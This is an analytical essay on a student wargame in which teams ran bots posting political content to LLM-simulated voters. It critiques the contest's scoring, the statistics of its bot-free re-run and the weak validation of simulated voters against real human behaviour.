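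Some teams reportedly identified simulated voters "with up to 85% accuracy" and wrote posts for them individually. This could mean that the teams could tell voters from player bots, or that they could tell which way a voter leaned. If it means the first, labelling every account a voter would have been right about 70% of the time, because the platform had 4,000 voters and 1,680 player bots. "Up to" also suggests that 85% was the best of several results. Nobody has published how the teams checked their guesses, or whether the tailored posts did better than general ones.

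UNSW found that quantity can rival quality, a result the scoring rule guaranteed on the leaderboard. The organisers could test whether it also held for voters' opinions by using their records of what voters read to compare those who read many poor posts with similar voters who read a few good ones. They have not published such a comparison.

The organisers counted posts and survey answers. Nearly everything else they have reported about tactics is the impression of people who watched the game closely or played it. Those impressions are useful, especially for learning what students will try, but they are a poor basis for ranking the tactics by effectiveness.

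### How the fourth-placed team won

The four teams with the most points went to the final, where a panel chose the winner. They came from QUT, UNSW, the University of Melbourne and Swinburne University. Mackey-Laws describes them competing in real time, but UNSW's report on the day describes presentations followed by questions from the judges. Because the panel chose the winner, CtN_QUT could overtake the three teams with more points without gaining any more itself.

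The judges liked the team's decision to focus on undecided voters in the final week. To find these voters, team members read posts themselves and used sentiment analysis, software that estimates whether a text is favourable or hostile. They then tried to make Hawthorne look trustworthy on matters such as credibility and social infrastructure, using both positive and negative messages. In their presentation, they said that undecided voters had no clear loyalty and wanted credible data and evidence, and that scepticism towards Hawthorne had fallen sharply in the last week.

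As an account of a campaign, this is much more interesting than a large number of posts, because it includes a theory of who could be persuaded and why. But other Hawthorne teams were campaigning in the same week, and the published account does not separate their effect from CtN_QUT's or report how the targeted voters voted. Sceptical posts might also have fallen because fewer voters were getting their posts noticed at all.

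Pearce said CtN_QUT's success showed that reducing scepticism could be as powerful as persuasion. However, that success was with three judges, and three teams, all working for Castillo, had scored more points. Hawthorne's election win does not prove Pearce's point either, since dozens of other teams took part. Being the only finalist on the winning side may have helped CtN_QUT with the judges, although UNSW attributes its success to its work on undecided voters.

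The judged final was still a good idea, because judges can ask teams why they did something and reward a thoughtful campaign that the scoring undervalues. But the judges met only the finalists, so they could not reward a subtler campaign that finished fifth or lower. An organiser who wants to reward strategy could let judges choose one or two finalists from written reports, regardless of points.

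### Testing the proposed repairs

Vassar and colleagues accept that the engagement score rewarded volume over nuance. For later rounds, they propose rewarding the quality of influence by giving weighted credit for lasting changes in voters' attitudes and less credit for each additional post. They do not specify formulas, so anyone testing these changes has to write their own.

The first option is to count only lasting changes. If one change in four survives for a week, the 1,000 changes in the worked example shrink to 250. The team with 1% of the posts then gets credit for about 46 and the team with 10% for about 220. Both scores are lower, but the larger team still has 4.8 times as many credits. Counting only lasting changes is better because a voter who flips back and forth no longer generates credit each time, but it still doesn't show who caused the changes.

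Requiring a switch to last a week would also clash with the extra weight for late changes, because a voter who switches the day before the election doesn't have a week left. The organisers could count the ballot as proof that the switch lasted, but then a brief change of mind on election day would earn full credit. They would probably have to reduce the late bonus or stop scoring new changes before the end.

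Diminishing returns do more to reduce the advantage of posting volume. One simple version divides each team's credit by the square root of its relative output, so a team with ten times as many posts has its credit divided by about 3.2. The larger team's 878 credits fall to 278, against 182 for the smaller one, so ten times the posts earn only about one and a half times the credit.

Most teams would still gain by posting more under this discount, because credit keeps rising until a team has about 6% of the content. An average team, with 1.4%, could double its output and get roughly a quarter more credit. Dividing credit by the number of posts itself would be too harsh. The team with 10% would end up with 88 credits, less than half the small team's total, and the best strategy would be to post hardly anything.

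Another tempting repair is to split the credit for each change equally among the posts that the voter had read. It seems fairer than paying every team in full, but it makes the problem worse:

| Rule | Credit for team with 1% of posts | Credit for team with 10% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Every team read gets full credit | 182 | 878 |
| Same, but only lasting changes count | 46 | 220 |
| Full credit divided by square root of output | 182 | 278 |
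| Full credit divided by output | 182 | 88 |
| One credit per change, split among posts read | 10 | 100 |
| Only changes above a baseline count | 0 | 0 |

The last row gives the right answer for the example, in which neither team had any effect. To score this way, the organisers would hide each team's posts from a random group of voters and compare that group with the rest. A team would earn points only if voters who could see its posts moved towards its candidate more than voters who could not. The organisers could do this because they controlled the feed, although the posts would still have some influence on the voters who could not see them, through news stories and other voters.

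One team's effect on the vote would usually be too small to detect, even if half the electorate never saw its posts. The vote shares of two random groups of 2,000 would typically differ by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, which is almost as large as the 1.78-point swing that the organisers attribute to all the teams together. Measuring opinions on many issues over four weeks would give more data and a better chance of telling the strongest teams from the weakest, but it might not reliably rank the teams in between.

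A limit on posts would be cruder but easier. If the larger team could write no more than the smaller one, both would have 182 credits in the example, and any remaining difference would come from what they wrote and whom it reached. The organisers would also need to stop counting likes from player bots, or teams would shift their effort from posting to liking. The planned blue-team phase would further discourage heavy posting if the bots that posted most were also the easiest for opponents to find.

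Students learned firsthand in the first round how quickly rewarding attention can turn a careful plan into spam, and a strict limit on posts would remove that lesson. An organiser could keep it and still test a limit by running two weeks under the old scoring and two under a cap, with the same teams and voters. The second half would also show which teams had a substantive message when they could no longer post 6,000 times a day.

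## Counting the vote and running the election again without bots

By UNSW's figures, Hawthorne won the original election with 51.28% of the vote and lost the re-run to Castillo, who had 50.5%. Hawthorne's share therefore fell to 49.5%, a swing of 1.78 percentage points. UNSW has elsewhere given the swing as 1.7% and as "almost two percentage points", which are less precise figures for the same result.

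These percentages fit an election in which all 4,000 simulated voters cast a ballot. Hawthorne would have won by 2,051 votes to 1,949 and lost the re-run by 1,980 to 2,020. The swing would be 71 votes, or one net vote for roughly every 100,000 bot posts. If 21 of Castillo's voters in the re-run had chosen Hawthorne instead, he would have won both times.

The July 2026 paper by Vassar and colleagues gives neither result, so the organisers' claim that the bots changed the outcome rests on one election with bots and one without. The strength of that claim depends on how much the result varies by chance alone.

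### Could chance explain the swing?

The voters change their minds partly at random, so two runs with the same posts would probably end with different totals. The swing is good evidence of an effect only if it is clearly larger than the usual gap between such runs. The organisers have not published a repeat of either election, so outsiders have to estimate that gap from assumptions about the voters.

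If every voter chooses independently, as if by tossing a coin, Hawthorne's share has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of √(0.25 / 4,000), or 0.79 points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of √2 × 0.79 = 1.12 points, because both runs vary. The 1.78-point swing is 1.6 times that (z = 1.6). Even if the bots had no effect, two runs would differ by at least 1.78 points about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). Researchers usually require less than 5% before they treat a difference as more than chance. The 11% counts gaps in both directions because both candidates had bots and the organisers had not predicted which one would gain.

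The change of winner is even weaker evidence than the swing. If each voter in both runs independently chose Hawthorne with a probability of 50.4%, halfway between the two results, the runs would elect different winners about 43% of the time.

Voters who choose by coin flip are an extreme case. Many of Kingston's voters may have been committed enough to vote the same way in both runs, which would reduce the difference that chance could produce between them. Voters may also have shifted together, which would increase it. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

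| How votes vary between runs | Standard error of the difference | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 voters flip coins independently | 1.12 points | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 400 voters flip coins and 3,600 vote the same way in both runs | 0.35 points | 5.0 | under 0.000001 |
| All 4,000 flip coins, and chance events in each run also tilt the whole electorate by about 1.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.7 | 0.48 |

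If only 10% of voters were open to persuasion, the bots almost certainly had an effect. If the whole electorate tended to drift one way or the other, a swing of this size would appear in about half of all pairs of runs. The totals from one re-run are compatible with all three rows.

If the organisers kept the individual ballots, they could narrow this down without another run by counting and publishing how many voters chose different candidates in the two runs. The 71-vote swing is the number who moved to Hawthorne minus the number who moved away from him, and its standard error is about the square root of the total number who moved in either direction. If 2,000 voters switched, as would be expected if they chose by coin flip, the standard error is about 45 votes and the swing is unremarkable. If only 200 switched, the standard error is about 14 votes and the swing is five times that size.

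It would not reveal whether the electorate drifted as a whole, and there are reasons to expect some drift. The voters saw the same homepage and read the same two news sites, so a post that happened to trend early in one run but not the other could have influenced hundreds of them. They also ran on LLMs, which tend to produce similar behaviour. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews 21 simulation studies and notes that, in those that checked, LLM agents typically vary less than human populations. That finding concerns differences between agents, not between runs, but similar voters are more likely to react to a chance event in the same way. Measuring the size of this effect would require repeated runs.

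### How many runs would settle it

Suppose the organisers ran the election several times with the bots' posts and several times without them, then compared the averages. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of Hawthorne's share among runs of the same condition, and δ is the effect the organisers want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ (80% power).

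If δ is 1.78 points and σ is 0.8 points, about the variation expected if voters flipped coins, the formula gives 3.2, so the organisers would need four runs per condition. If σ is 2 points, they would need about 20. When few runs are needed, the formula slightly underestimates the number because it assumes σ is known. The organisers would have to estimate σ from those same runs, so five or six would be safer than four.

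The calculation also assumes that the true effect is as large as the observed one. If it were half as large, the organisers would need about four times as many runs. It would be sensible to run each condition five times, estimate σ, and then decide how many more runs to do.

Repetition on this scale is already normal in some of the field. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 simulations of 30 days on a technology forum, changing only the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. It argues that differences between runs are part of what a simulation has to describe, because early chance events can change how a run develops. Other studies use fewer runs. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes some experiments with only three for each LLM or scenario, although it includes a table of what was repeated in every case study and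 how the variation was measured. Kingston's organisers could publish the same information in two lines.

Running the election again would be expensive because each run simulates thousands of LLM voters over a four-week campaign. The organisers could cut the cost of each run to roughly a quarter by storing the state of the simulation a week before the vote and restarting from there, with and without the final week's bot posts. This would measure only the bots' effect in the last week, but that week includes the period in which CtN_QUT said it had won over undecided voters.

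### What the re-run has to hold constant

The original election was a live event in which students adjusted their bots for four weeks, while the re-run was a simulation done afterwards. Any difference in how the software ran, such as its speed or the LLM version, could have affected the vote along with the missing bot posts. The organisers could make a fairer comparison by running two replays, one with the recorded bot posts at their original times and one without them.

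Repeating the replay with posts would be useful by itself, because it would show how much the result varies between runs. The original result would look stable if Hawthorne got about 51.3% each time, but the original pair of elections would prove very little if he got 49% in one run and 52% in another. This is the easiest serious test of the claim, and the organisers have not reported doing it.

According to UNSW, Pearce removed all the content that the teams had generated before running the election again. UNSW does not specify whether the re-run kept the posts and stories that the voters and journalists had written, many of them presumably in response to bots. If it did, Kingston's voters were still reading claims that had started with the students, and the swing understates the bots' effect. If the simulation instead generated everything afresh, the comparison is cleaner, but chance could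 have had a larger effect on the result because every post and news story could be different.

Researchers who simulate epidemics have the same problem when they compare an outbreak with and without a vaccine. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that the gap between two simulations combines the real effect with random noise, and the noise can hide a small effect. A useful vaccine can even appear to increase disease. They start from a standard formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between outcomes X and Y:

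var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together. If the same chance events happen in both runs, the covariance is large and much of the noise cancels out.

Starting both runs from the same random seed usually fails to achieve this, because a program takes its random numbers from a list in order. Suppose that in the played election the 500th number decides whether Tomasi, the invented ferry mechanic, changes his mind after reading a bot's post, and the 501st decides whether his neighbour reads the news. Without the bot's post, the program skips the decision about Tomasi, so the neighbour gets the 500th number and everyone after him also gets a different one. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates the fault with a placebo vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether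 the vaccine works uses up extra random numbers, so the simulated epidemic takes a different course.

Their solution is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "Tomasi, day 12, reads the Herald column". The same event then gets the same number in every run, whatever happened before it. For some of the disease models Klein and colleagues tested, matching random numbers in a similar way cut the number of simulations needed more than tenfold.

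Matching runs would probably help less in Kingston, because an LLM's choice of words is also partly random, and once two runs contain different posts, many later events in one have no counterpart in the other. But if matching produced a correlation of even 0.5 between paired runs, 10 runs per condition would be enough, instead of the 20 otherwise needed when σ is 2 points. The organisers have not said whether they matched the original election and the re-run.

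### The weekly polls

The weekly polls decided which side's teams received a bonus in the story score. They are also the obvious place to look for signs that a campaign was working, but they are much noisier than the final vote. A poll of 357 voters, about one in eleven of Kingston's electorate, has a margin of error of about 5 points, meaning that 95% of such polls would put a candidate within 5 points of the true figure. The change between two separate polls of that size has a margin of error of about 7 points.

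A poll this small could not reliably detect a shift like the 1.78-point swing. Even if Hawthorne's real support was 51.28%, about three in ten polls would have shown Castillo ahead, and her teams would have received the bonus. A change in the lead would also mean little, because in a race that stayed exactly level, four polls in a row would show the same leader only one time in eight.

To show that the players swung the polls, researchers would need a change of more than about 7 points between two polls. They would also need polls from a run without bots, because the candidates' debates and the news could also have moved opinion.

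The simulation stored every voter's preferred candidate, so the organisers could have avoided sampling error by counting all 4,000 preferences each day. A chart of these counts alongside the same counts from the re-run would show when the two elections diverged. A gap that opened on the second day and then stayed the same would suggest a chance event early on. A gap that widened steadily as the bots posted would fit the organisers' explanation better, although the comparison would still rest on one run of each election.

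### Two campaigns and one swing

The re-run removed both candidates' bots at once, so the 1.78-point swing is what remained after their effects had partly cancelled out. Even if repeated runs confirmed the swing, it would not measure how powerful the bots were.

The next table gives two invented explanations of the published result. In the first, Hawthorne's bots have a small effect and Castillo's have none. In the second, both campaigns have large effects, and Hawthorne's is slightly larger. For simplicity, each campaign has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

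| Bots present | Hawthorne's share if bots are weak | Hawthorne's share if bots are strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Hawthorne's only | 51.3% | 59.5% |
| Castillo's only | 49.5% | 41.3% |
| Both | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The organisers have published results only for the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both columns. Bots that could move 10% of the electorate and bots that could barely move 2% would therefore have produced the same headline result. The figure of 100,000 posts per net vote has the same weakness. It comes from two sides working against each other, so a campaign without an opponent might have needed far fewer posts.

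The number of teams on each side would not settle the matter either. If the 42 teams on the scoreboard were split 19 for Hawthorne and 23 for Castillo, for example, Hawthorne won with fewer teams, perhaps because those teams posted more or wrote better posts.

The swing describes the bots' net effect, but the change of winner depended as much on how close the race was already. Adding 1.78 points to Hawthorne's share changes the winner only if he would otherwise have had between 48.22% and 50%. The vote in Kingston fell in that narrow range because the organisers had designed a close contest, with voters who began evenly split. From a starting point of 45% or 55%, the same swing would not have changed the winner.

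### Better comparisons

The most useful addition would be to run the election with only one side's bots, which would fill in the middle rows of the table. Measuring one campaign's effect may also take fewer runs than confirming the net swing, because that effect could be larger. If Hawthorne's bots alone added 5 points and σ was 2, the formula above gives about three runs per condition, compared with 20 for the net effect.

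Many of the students' bots spent their time arguing with bots on the other side, so replaying the recorded posts with one side missing would leave replies to posts that no longer existed. The organisers could delete those replies, or run the teams' programs again and let them respond to the new situation. Running the programs again is more realistic but loses whatever the students did by hand.

To learn how much volume mattered, the organisers could delete a random half of only one side's posts. Choosing at random keeps the mix of messages the same. Halving the posts from Hawthorne's bots should undo much of their success if it came from volume, but very little of it if voters had already seen more of these posts than could affect them. Halving both sides' posts would be less informative, since the two reductions would partly cancel out.

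Removing the bots' posts changed both how much there was to read and what it said, and gave ordinary voters' posts a better chance of reaching the homepage. Another comparison would separate these effects by replacing each bot post with a harmless one, about recipes or ferry timetables, from the same account at the same time and with the same number of likes. If Hawthorne did as well with the harmless posts, his bots had helped him by crowding out other people's posts, and their arguments had made no difference.

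The organisers could also swap the candidates' names in all the bots' posts, so that messages written for Hawthorne supported Castillo. If the better campaign had produced the swing, Castillo should gain this time. If Hawthorne gained again, the likelier explanation would be something about the voters or the LLMs behind them. The posts would need careful editing, because an argument written for a left-leaning candidate may not make sense for a right-leaning one.

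Other simulated elections already separate causes in this way. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), researchers randomly assigned simulated adults to groups and recorded whether they voted. One group received no message encouraging them to vote. By comparing it with the other groups, the researchers could separate the effect of plain information from the influence of followed accounts, close friends, and a message about what large numbers of people were doing. The Kingston re-run had an equivalent of the no-message group, but it combined everything the bots did into a single treatment.

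*ElecTwit* (2026), a study of persuasion in simulated elections, used a simpler precaution. In one group of simulations, the researchers kept the seed fixed and changed which LLM played each candidate. In another, they kept the number of agents using each LLM the same and changed only the seed, which also gave the voters new backgrounds. This helped them distinguish the influence of the candidates' LLMs from that of the voters the candidates happened to face. The groups were small, with 11 simulations in all, but an organiser could easily adopt the same approach of changing one thing at a time.

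### Would another version of Kingston give the same answer?

Repeating the election with new seeds would show how stable the result is for this simulation, but not whether it depends on choices that shouldn't matter, such as how the software words a voter's profile.

Such choices can have large effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of LLM agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers kept the agents' strategic personality the same and changed only the format of its description. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0% when they replaced a plain paragraph with a descriptive list. With a model from DeepSeek, changing the format never changed the cooperation rate by more than 7.7 percentage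 points.

A ten-round game is very different from a four-week election, and these results do not mean that Kingston was equally fragile. *FlockVote* (2025), which simulates US presidential elections, is a closer comparison. It used eight politically neutral versions of the same background information and found that small differences in wording changed the predicted vote in Pennsylvania. Reordering the answer options alone made "swing agents" switch their vote completely.

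If Kingston's voters chose from a list of two names, the order of the names could have favoured one candidate. The same advantage in both elections would have had little effect on the swing between them, but it could still have affected who won. Castillo won the re-run by only 40 votes, so her place on the list might have decided it.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and several of the same colleagues had already argued that researchers making stronger claims should test more alternative versions of a simulation. Even someone using a simulation only to suggest ideas should show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Explanations of why something happened need more checks, and claims about real policies or interventions need the most.

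By that standard, the published evidence from Kingston does not yet support even an exploratory claim that bots change elections, because it consists of one comparison in one version of the simulation. The organisers have claimed much more. UNSW wrote that the contest had "conclusively demonstrated" the power of AI to produce effective misinformation, and Pearce called it a case study of what real campaigns might achieve. Few classroom exercises would meet such a strict standard, but they also rarely make claims about real elections.

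Nobody can test every setting, and it isn't always clear in advance which ones to choose. The two papers by Ye and colleagues both include a simulated social network of 100 GPT-5.2 agents. In the first, showing the agents more recommended posts made them interact more with people who shared their views, while changing how often they were active had no clear effect. In the second, the researchers found the reverse. For Kingston, the best settings to test are those most directly connected to the vote: the rule for changing a voter's mind, the LLM behind the voters, the wording of their profiles and the order of the names on the ballot.

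An organiser with enough money for 40 runs could begin with five replays that include all the bots' posts and five that include none, using matched random numbers. If the results of the two sets clearly differ, the next ten runs should test the one-sided campaigns, five for each candidate, and another ten should test harmless posts and half volume. The last ten could repeat the basic comparison with a different LLM behind the voters. If the results of the first two sets overlap heavily, it would be better to use the remaining 30 runs on the same two conditions, to establish whether the bots changed the vote before studying how.

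## Checking whether simulated voters behave like real ones

Repeated runs could show that the bots reliably shift the vote in Kingston, but not that the same posts would shift votes elsewhere. That depends on whether the simulated voters respond to posts the way people do. Researchers test this by comparing a simulation with human data, a process called validation.

A simulation of people can match reality in several ways. It matches an individual if Tomasi, the invented voter, gives the same answers to a questionnaire as a real ferry mechanic with the same background. It matches the group total if 4,000 simulated voters divide on an issue in the same proportions as 4,000 real ones, even if the wrong individuals hold each view. It matches how opinions change only if similar numbers of people in both groups change their minds after reading the same posts, ideally in response to the same ones.

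A simulation can support a claim about persuasion only if its voters change their opinions as real voters do. Two simulated electorates could both match a real one that is split evenly between two candidates, even if reading 100 hostile posts converts 1% of voters in the first and 63% in the second. If the two campaigns are equally active, their effects cancel out and both electorates stay evenly split, so comparing them with opinion polls would not show which one is realistic.

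### What the organisers have checked

The organisers have not published any of these checks. Vassar and colleagues explain how they built the voters but do not compare them with people. The nearest thing in their paper is a survey question about whether students could tell simulated voters from rival teams' bots. LLMs generated both groups' posts, so the answers cannot show whether either group resembled people.

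Kingston has no real citizens to survey, so individual answers and group totals are hard to check. Researchers could still check how opinions change by teaching real people about Hawthorne and Castillo and then showing them the students' posts.

Studies in this field often lack validation. Larooij and Törnberg's systematic review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that simulation researchers had not dealt with the problem adequately. They argue that LLMs may make it worse, because it is harder to see why an LLM agent acts as it does than why a simple rule-based agent does. More than a year later, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still described methods for validating LLM agents as "nascent".

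### Matching surveys and experiments

LLMs do best at predicting average results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of validation methods, describes a test on 70 survey experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the average effects on people at about 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. An LLM can therefore be a good guide to which experiments will have large or small effects.

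Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. Simulated voters validated by correlation might show which of two campaigns was better, but not whether a simulated 1.78-point swing in Kingston would be 1.78 points or 0.2 points among real people.

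LLMs are much worse at predicting individuals. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built LLM copies of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their copies answered the same questions, giving 164 outcomes to compare.

The correlation between the copies' answers and those of the people they represented averaged only 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the copies scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. An LLM given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, so the hundreds of further answers used to build the copies added almost nothing to their accuracy. The copies' average answer also differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes.

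An earlier study, based on two-hour interviews, reported much better results. Its agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study used well-known surveys and experiments, which the LLM may have encountered in training. Their own questions were new to the copies, so their study is the better test for a simulation like Kingston, where voters react to new posts.

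### Matching changes of mind

Studies of opinion change are the most relevant to the wargame, and their results are the least encouraging. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again. Each of six LLMs simulated every participant, using the same comments and that person's demographic details, personality and starting opinion.

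For five of the six models, the researchers found no consistent tendency to end up more for or against a statement than the participants did. Individual errors were still large, but they went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, at 0.011 points on a five-point scale, but missed the typical individual's final opinion by 0.82 points. The models also changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by less. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

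The results were worse when the models had to generate the starting opinions from a person's demographic details and personality, and all six failed to reproduce either the initial or the final opinions. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors carry over from one round to the next and the voters become less realistic as the simulation continues. Kingston's voters started with generated opinions and updated them for four weeks, so both problems applied to them.

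*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight LLMs on records from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random answers would have been wrong 50% of the time.

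This is a hard test, since a human stranger might not guess the poster's reaction well either. The differences between models are more worrying for anyone building a simulated electorate. Judging by the published error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a third. If the organisers let an LLM decide when a simulated voter changed his mind, their choice of model could have more than doubled the number of changes.

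The models also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to accept replies that introduced new content. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. Tactics that student teams learned on Legit Social may therefore work better on LLMs than on real voters.

How much of this applies to Kingston depends on its update function, which is unpublished. If the function used an LLM to judge each post, it probably shared some of these biases. If it mostly counted posts, it avoided them but still needed a realistic rate of persuasion. Pohl and colleagues found that newer and more capable models did not always do better, so using a newer model would not necessarily fix the biases.

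### Too little variety and too much agreement

LLM agents vary less than people and also agree more readily. In *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), 2,788 Americans discussed controversial topics in 697 groups of four. Each person talked with the other three in turn and privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after. The researchers then had LLM agents, each based on one participant, hold the same discussions.

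The spread of private opinions within a group (the standard deviation) fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among agents using the model Llama 3.1 8B. One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that mainstream news was untrustworthy, but the agent based on that person wrote of "a change of heart" and moved from one end of the scale to the other. Training the model on other groups' discussions reduced the fall in spread to 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups. Human data can therefore correct much of the excess agreement, although Chuang and colleagues still found errors in how individual opinions changed.

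LLMs also avoid disagreement when they write. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, had GPT-4 write replacements for comments that 487 users posted in 2016 on two Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton. In the Trump forum, 22.3% of the users had a history of opposing the forum's candidate, compared with 11.0% in the Clinton forum. Opposition almost disappeared in the comments GPT-4 wrote for them. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 an invented history of strong opposition, fewer than 30% of its comments opposed the candidate. GPT-4 also classified the comments, so its errors could have affected these percentages.

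A simulation can exaggerate a swing if its voters' opinions vary too little. Suppose that opinions run from −1 (firmly for Castillo) to 1 (firmly for Hawthorne), that everyone above 0 votes for Hawthorne, and that a campaign moves everyone 0.05 towards him. If opinions are spread evenly over the whole scale, 2.5% of voters cross the middle and switch. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the same campaign makes 5% switch.

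The direction of the error is not always so predictable. Pohl and colleagues found frequent but small changes. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) reports abrupt shifts where a standard mathematical model of opinion change produced gradual ones. The organisers therefore could not correct Kingston's result by dividing the swing by a standard factor.

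### Political lean and sensitivity to the prompt

An LLM's political lean could have affected a contest between a left-leaning and a right-leaning candidate. Peng and colleagues list ideological bias as one of the five main distortions in their digital copies, but Cirulli and colleagues found no strong or systematic difference in how GPT-4 treated the Trump and Clinton forums. The lean seems to depend on the model and the task.

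A general preference for the left would have helped Hawthorne in both elections, but he lost the re-run. A tendency to find left-wing arguments more convincing would be harder to notice, because it would matter most when the platform was full of arguments. It could have produced a swing to Hawthorne even if Castillo's bots were as good as Hawthorne's. The organisers could test for it by showing the voters equally strong arguments for each side and counting how many changed their minds.

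The wording of a prompt can also change how persuadable a simulated voter seems. All eight models Chen and colleagues tested became harder to persuade when they predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. In the UK study, Gemini 3 Flash's support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points when it rated a statement in favour of the policy, but by only 0.05 when it rated a statement against it. People's support fell by similar amounts, 0.43 points with the first statement and 0.36 with the second.

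This kind of instability can be easy to miss when a simulation's overall results look realistic. Ye and colleagues give the example of a simulation that always produces separate political communities but puts different agents in them each time. It would match a real network's overall pattern but wouldn't explain how anyone joined a community.

### What unvalidated simulations can still do

The case for simulation is partly ethical, since nobody should release hundreds of deceptive bots into a real election to see what happens. Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues (2025) argue in *BluePrint* for simulating misinformation and coordinated manipulation because these are often too risky or impractical to study with people.

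Simulations can also record everything each voter reads. Chuang and colleagues point out that data from real social networks may not show what each person saw or how their opinion developed. Researchers can see who replied to a post, but often have to guess who read it without replying. On Legit Social, the organisers could trace a false claim from the first bot that posted it to the last voter who read it.

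These advantages are most useful for comparing designs. The organisers could replay the same bot activity under two trending algorithms, one of which ignored likes from coordinated accounts, and measure how much bot content reached the homepage. The result would depend on how the simulated voters browse and like posts, but their political opinions would not need to be realistic. Comparing two messages is riskier, because LLMs and people differ in which messages persuade them. Forecasting a swing is riskiest, because the simulation has to get the size of the effect right.

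Simulations can also help researchers prepare studies of people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes using simulated respondents to find survey questions that demographic groups might interpret differently. The researchers then revise the questions and put them to people, so a mistake by the LLM wastes some time but isn't reported as a finding.

### TeleTwin, fitted to real channels

Calibration means adjusting a simulation until its output matches real data. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) describe in unusual detail how they did this for Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They collected 1.07 million messages posted from March to August 2025 by 195 public channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. They built and tuned the simulation on data from March to May and tested it on data from June to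 August, a period that included the June war between Israel and Iran.

They simulated 100 channels with an LLM and replayed the real posts of 20 official and state media channels as a source of news. Each simulated channel received its real counterpart's description, eight of its past posts as examples of style, and its usual sources for forwarding. The researchers then calculated how much it should post in each hour:

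λ = r × a × p

Here r is the number of messages the channel posts on an active day, a is the share of days it is active, and p is the share of its messages that fall in that hour. A channel that posts 30 messages on an active day, is active on 80% of days and posts 10% of its messages between 9 and 10 a.m. should average 2.4 messages in that hour.

Next, they compared short test runs with real activity in May and tried to correct the differences. About 10% of real messages were forwarded, but small changes to the prompt moved the simulated share between 2% and 24%. They solved this by calculating the number of forwards from each channel's past behaviour and letting the LLM choose only which messages to forward. The simulated channels also wrote about the conflict too often, in 52% of messages compared with 19% in reality. Telling the LLM the right share did not help, but choosing style examples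 that reflected each channel's usual mix of topics reduced the figure to 40%.

The researchers disclose that they had noticed the excess in the test period, but they chose the correction using only May data. The table shows how the version without that correction performed from June to August. The simple model in the middle column uses no LLM and just posts more when the official channels do.

| Measure | TeleTwin | Simple model | Real channels |
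|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real daily number of posts about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Posts about the conflict on the first day of the war, relative to the week before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 times |
| Share of posts about the conflict | 52.1% | 22.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of forwarded posts that at least four channels forwarded | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

TeleTwin reproduced the rise and fall of attention to a war without being given information about the war, but it greatly underestimated the first day's surge. Correcting the mix of topics increased the simulated surge from 2.2 times to 3.0 times. Matching the amount of activity did not produce a realistic variety of content. The simulated channels scored about 40 times as high as the real ones on a measure of how often different channels posted messages with nearly the same meaning.

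TeleTwin does not simulate subscribers, so it has no audience whose opinions could change. But some of its channels repeated invented claims after the researchers added campaign channels for them to follow. In two runs of one campaign, channels restated the campaign's claims in 46 and 31 posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had no data on how real channels would have responded to the same claims, so these figures do not measure real influence.

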